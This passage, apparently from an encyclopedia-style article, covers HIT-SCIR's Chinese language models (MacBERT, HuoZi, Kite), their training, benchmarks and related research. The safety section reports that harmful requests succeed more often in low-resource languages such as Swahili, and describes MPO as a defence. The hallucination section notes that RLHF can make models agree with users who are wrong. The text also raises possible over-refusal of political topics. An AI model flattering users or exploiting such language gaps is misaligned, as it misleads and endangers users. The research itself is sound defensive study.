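To find out which changes mattered, Cui and colleagues removed them one at a time from the large model. Without the similar words, its average score over eight tasks fell from 87.18 to 86.88. Removing either the longer runs of words or the ordering exercise had almost the same effect. These averages use the best of ten runs, and differences of 0.3 could be partly due to chance.

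A separate experiment better supports the idea behind MacBERT. Cui and colleagues tried different replacements for masked words and tracked scores on CMRC 2018 and DRCD during training. Random words worked consistently better than the mask symbol, and similar words worked best. Since even random words helped, some of the benefit probably came from removing the mask symbol.

MacBERT depends on having a good supply of similar words. Bai (2026), in *Tiny-Scale Chinese BERT Pretraining*, trained very small models with character masking, whole word masking and a version of MacBERT with only 222 synonym entries. The MacBERT version was far worse than the others at predicting ordinary text. However, synonyms replaced only about one in a thousand of the selected positions, and nearly all the rest received the usual mask symbol. Such a small change seems unlikely to make the model so much worse, so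 a programming error may be the cause. Bai did not fine-tune the models on any task, and the comparison of character and whole word masking gave mixed results.

### The IEEE award

The journal version of the BERT-wwm paper, which also covers MacBERT, won the IEEE Signal Processing Society award announced in January 2026. According to iFLYTEK (2026), other researchers had cited it more than 1,900 times, and the project had more than 10,000 GitHub stars.

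The company's notice names only its own iFLYTEK Research Institute as the author. The paper lists HIT-SCIR first, and three of its five authors, Che Wanxiang, Liu Ting and Qin Bing, belonged to HIT. The lead author, Cui Yiming, belonged to both iFLYTEK and HIT, as a principal researcher at HFL and a doctoral student. Only Yang Ziqing listed iFLYTEK alone.

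## HuoZi and later research on large language models

The HuoZi (活字, "movable type") models generate new text, unlike BERT-wwm. They predict the next token, add it to the text and repeat, which lets them hold a conversation, do arithmetic or write a computer program.

HIT-SCIR began a closed trial of HuoZi in May 2023, when it also published a report on OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Four public versions followed:

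| Version | Released | Starting point | Main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | August 2023 | BLOOM | Fine-tuning on about 15 billion tokens |
| 2.0 | August 2023 | HuoZi 1.0 | RLHF |
| 3.0 | February 2024 | Mixtral-8x7B, adapted to Chinese | Fine-tuning on about 300,000 lines of instructions |
| 3.5 | September 2024 | HuoZi 3.0 and two related models | Merging, then more fine-tuning |

HIT-SCIR did not pre-train any of them from scratch. BLOOM is a multilingual model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, and Mixtral comes from the French company Mistral.

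### HuoZi 1.0 and 2.0

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. HIT-SCIR fine-tuned BLOOM on instructions paired with suitable responses so that HuoZi 1.0 would answer. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 both have 7 billion parameters, hence the "7b" in *huozi-7b-rlhf*, the name of HIT-SCIR's download page for 2.0.

For HuoZi 2.0, the centre used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual form of this method, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict people's choices:

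probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 0, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write replies with higher scores.

HIT-SCIR released 16,900 human preference labels with HuoZi 2.0. The labels record which of HuoZi's replies people preferred, and other developers can use them to train reward models. According to the centre, version 2.0 wrote much longer replies than 1.0, followed instructions better and reasoned more clearly.

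### Adding Chinese to Mixtral

Mixtral was a much stronger starting point than BLOOM, but its vocabulary contained few Chinese characters. When a character is missing from the vocabulary, the software breaks it into bytes, the units in which computers store text. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, and each byte becomes a token. If 滨 were missing, for example, 哈尔滨 (Harbin) would take five tokens instead of three.

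Those extra tokens make Chinese slower and more expensive to process, because the model produces its output one token at a time. They also use up the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Mixtral's window holds about 32,000 tokens, so a 20,000-character Chinese document would fit at one token per character but not at two.

HIT-SCIR therefore added Chinese tokens to the vocabulary. New tokens start without useful vectors, so the centre also continued Mixtral's pre-training so that the model could learn to use them. The centre released the resulting model, Chinese-Mixtral-8x7B, on 18 January 2024, and fine-tuned it to make HuoZi 3.0.

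### Two experts out of eight

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each token passes through only some of its parameters. An ordinary language model has one feed-forward network in every layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Mixtral has eight of these networks, called experts, in every layer, and a small router picks two of them for each token.

The router gives every expert a score, and the layer combines the outputs of the two with the highest scores:

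output = w₁ × output of expert 1 + w₂ × output of expert 2

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and depend on the two scores. If the scores are 3 and 2, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The next token may go to a different pair of experts, and the same token may go to different pairs in different layers. The router learns its choices during training, so nobody assigns one expert to mathematics and another to poetry.

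HuoZi 3.0 has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, according to Harbin Institute of Technology's documentation. These figures imply that each expert has about 5.6 billion parameters across all layers, and that every token uses the remaining parameters outside the experts, just under 2 billion. The total is lower than the 56 billion suggested by "8x7B" in Mixtral's name because the experts share the rest of the network.

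The design saves computation but not memory, because the model might use any expert for the next token. The full model takes up 95 gigabytes, more than a single Nvidia A100 processor can hold. Developers can shrink it by storing each parameter less precisely. HuoZi 3.0 needs 28 gigabytes at roughly four bits per parameter and 18 at roughly two bits. The smallest version uses 9.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some home computers have, when only 16 of its layers are on the graphics card and the rest are on the computer's main processor. Such heavy compression usually makes a model's answers worse.

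Even the full model is small by late-2026 standards. iFLYTEK's open model Spark-X2.6 has 293 billion parameters and uses 30 billion of them for each token, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026).

### Merging models to make HuoZi 3.5

HuoZi 3.5 has the same structure as 3.0. HIT-SCIR made it from three models that all descended from Chinese-Mixtral-8x7B:

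1. The centre fine-tuned Chinese-Mixtral on the dataset from HuoZi 1.0. The resulting model, checkpoint 1, knew more than HuoZi 3.0 but was much worse at following instructions and less safe.
2. It trained checkpoint 1 on additional data to improve its instruction following, which produced checkpoint 2. During this training, it randomly varied how the software split words into tokens. "Segmentation" might be "segment" and "ation" in one pass and "seg", "ment" and "ation" in another. This method, called BPE dropout, makes a model less sensitive to small changes in wording or spelling.
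3. It merged checkpoints 1 and 2 with HuoZi 3.0 to make checkpoint 3.
4. It fine-tuned checkpoint 3 on instructions once more, and released the result as HuoZi 3.5.

Merging combines the parameters of several models into one set. The simplest way is to average them. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model, 0.3 in another and 0.7 in a third, the merged model gets 0.4. This can work when the models were trained from the same starting model, because parameters in the same position usually still have similar functions. HIT-SCIR followed a method from Cui Yiming, lead author on the BERT-wwm paper, who had used it on Chinese versions of Llama.

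A merged model needs no more memory than one of the models it combines, and merging takes far less computation than training. But averaging can disturb abilities that depend on combinations of many parameters, which may be why the centre fine-tuned the model again. HIT-SCIR reported that HuoZi 3.5 improved on HuoZi 3.0 in knowledge, mathematics, coding, following Chinese instructions and safety in Chinese.

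### What the scores show

Harbin Institute of Technology published these results with HuoZi 3.0. Baichuan2-13B is a model from the Chinese company Baichuan that uses all of its 13 billion parameters for every token. The first four rows are percentages, and the others are scores out of 10.

| Test | HuoZi 1.0 | HuoZi 2.0 | HuoZi 3.0 | Baichuan2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (knowledge, Chinese) | 37.27 | 32.05 | 51.82 | 56.13 |
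| GAOKAO (Chinese university entrance exam) | 19.72 | 22.97 | 41.21 | 48.99 |
| MMLU (knowledge, English) | 39.68 | 38.04 | 69.48 | 54.50 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.99 | 19.86 | 65.81 | 25.17 |
| Conversation, Chinese | 4.48 | 5.08 | 6.29 | 6.74 |
| Conversation, English | 4.34 | 4.79 | 7.62 | 6.59 |
| Safety, Chinese | 7.18 | 6.68 | 7.58 | 8.30 |

After RLHF, the model conversed better but scored lower on safety and on most tests of knowledge, though its entrance exam score rose by about three points. C-Eval has four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score about 25%, and version 2.0 scored only seven points above that.

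Even the gain in conversation is uncertain. The test has only 80 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4 marks the replies. Language models tend to give longer replies higher marks, and HuoZi 2.0's replies were much longer than HuoZi 1.0's. The lower safety score is also hard to interpret. Perhaps the people comparing replies preferred helpful ones, and the model became more likely to help with harmful requests too, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

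HuoZi 3.0 did better than both earlier versions on every test in the table, and most of its gain in knowledge probably came from the change of starting model. HIT-SCIR's work on 3.5 is good evidence of this. BLOOM trained on the 1.0 instruction data scored 37.27 on C-Eval, while Chinese-Mixtral trained on the same data scored higher than HuoZi 3.0's 51.82.

Mixtral's influence also shows in the comparison with Baichuan2-13B. HuoZi 3.0 was well ahead in English and mathematics but behind on all the Chinese tests. It scored higher for conversation in English than in Chinese, although the Chinese test is a translation of the English one, adapted for Chinese readers. HuoZi 3.0 and Baichuan2-13B require similar computation, since both use about 13 billion parameters per token, but HuoZi 3.0 has more than three times as many parameters in total.

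HuoZi 3.0 scored higher than Aurora-Plus, another Chinese adaptation of Mixtral, on C-Eval (51.82 against 47.67), Chinese conversation (6.29 against 5.47) and safety (7.58 against 6.70). Because both models are based on Mixtral, the comparison helps isolate HIT-SCIR's own contribution. However, they were fine-tuned on different data, so the added vocabulary may account for only part of the lead.

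HuoZi 3.0 scored lower on safety than three of the four outside models in the comparison, including Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B (8.13), which came from the centre's joint laboratory with iFLYTEK. HIT-SCIR wrote the safety test, which includes requests involving violence, pornography and "sensitive" material, and has kept the questions private. This stops other developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. In China "sensitive" often means politically sensitive, so a high score could partly reflect a refusal to discuss politics.

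HIT-SCIR first published a score of 40.85% for HuoZi 3.0 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It later corrected the score because it had mistakenly tested the model with a method meant for models that have not been fine-tuned.

### Licence and use

The HuoZi source code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone who wants to use the models commercially must register with HIT-SCIR and obtain written permission. The BERT-wwm models have no such condition.

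Few people seem to have downloaded HuoZi from Hugging Face. HIT-SCIR's *huozi-7b-sft* page listed 25 downloads in a month for version 1.0, and its *Huozi 3.0* page listed 83 for the full version 3.0. These figures exclude downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese site that also offers 3.0 and may be easier to reach from within China.

### A classification of hallucinations

HIT-SCIR warns users that HuoZi can produce factual errors. Researchers call such errors hallucinations when they sound plausible. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023), written by members of the centre with colleagues from Huawei, divides hallucinations into two groups. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or the text provided, or contradict the model's own reasoning.

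Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether an output matched a source text, such as an article the model was summarising. That works less well for a chatbot, which often answers without any source. The survey's examples show the five main types:

| Type | Request | Faulty reply |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | List Thomas Edison's main contributions | Edison developed the first practical telephone |
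| Factual fabrication | Describe the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower | It wiped out the "Parisian tiger" |
| Instruction inconsistency | Translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish | The capital of France is Paris |
| Context inconsistency | Summarise a passage placing the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region | The Nile begins in mountain ranges |
| Logical inconsistency | Solve 2x + 3 = 11 | 2x = 8, so x = 3 |

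The reply about Paris is true, so a fact-checker would miss the error.

Huang and colleagues traced hallucinations to the training data, the training methods and the way models generate text. Two of the causes are relevant to building models like HuoZi. Fine-tuning a model on facts it did not learn in pre-training can make it more likely to hallucinate, especially if the examples include no answers like "I don't know". RLHF can train a model to agree with users even when they are wrong, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers to true ones.

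### Safety in less common languages

Many models refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in languages with less training data. Zhao Yanyan, Qin Bing and their co-authors tried to carry the English behaviour over to other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, started from a measure they call the reward gap:

reward gap = average log-probability per token of a safe answer − the same average for an unsafe answer

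A large gap means the model strongly favours the safe answer. For Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gap averaged 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Harmful requests succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

Their method, MPO, trains the model to bring the gap in each other language close to the English one. For each example, it reduces

(β × gap in the other language − original gap in English)²

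where β is a fixed scaling factor. A second term penalises changes to the model's internal representation of the English request, to protect what it can already do.

The researchers took 100 English examples, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and translated them into six languages with Google Translate, for 700 pairs including the originals. They tested Llama on MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests in several languages. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded. DPO and ORPO are existing methods that also train on pairs of better and worse answers. ORPO was the best of the nine alternatives tested.

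| Language | Original Llama | DPO | ORPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.60 | 6.35 | 9.52 | 2.22 |
| Chinese | 20.32 | 3.17 | 2.86 | 0.95 |
| Korean | 52.38 | 15.87 | 15.24 | 4.76 |
| Arabic | 16.83 | 2.54 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Bengali | 49.52 | 22.86 | 18.73 | 12.38 |
| Swahili | 37.78 | 37.14 | 21.27 | 10.79 |
| Average | 31.91 | 14.65 | 11.48 | 5.98 |

In Swahili, DPO barely reduced the success rate, while MPO cut it by more than two-thirds. The gain was smaller for Google's Gemma 2, which was safer to begin with. Its average fell from 10.95% to 6.77%.

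Using the English gap as the target seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili gap instead, Llama's average rose to 44.50%, which was worse than with no extra training.

Safety training did not cause a broad loss of ability in Llama like the one seen in HuoZi 2.0. Llama's average score across the six other languages fell from 45.35 to 44.67 on a knowledge test but rose from 40.13 to 44.67 in mathematics. These tests do not measure whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

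The success rates may also overstate the danger in some languages. The researchers counted any reply other than a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply was irrelevant. A model with poor Swahili could therefore look unsafe when it had misunderstood the request. The researchers tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

### Kite, a model for aerospace

On 9 January 2026, Harbin Institute of Technology announced 风筝 ("Kite") 2.0 on its site for the centre, describing it as a large model for aerospace knowledge.

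The earlier Kite was for young enthusiasts as well as professionals, according to SourcePulse's *FengZhengLLM*, a summary of the project's code page. Its developers, mostly students in the centre's text generation group, first trained it on aerospace documents from websites, books and academic papers, then fine-tuned it on instructions and conversations. Kite could search for relevant documents before answering, which helps a model with facts it has not memorised. It worked mainly in Chinese, covered basic aerospace knowledge and answered more than 7,000 questions through a public site, Satellite Encyclopedia. The developers allowed academic use only.
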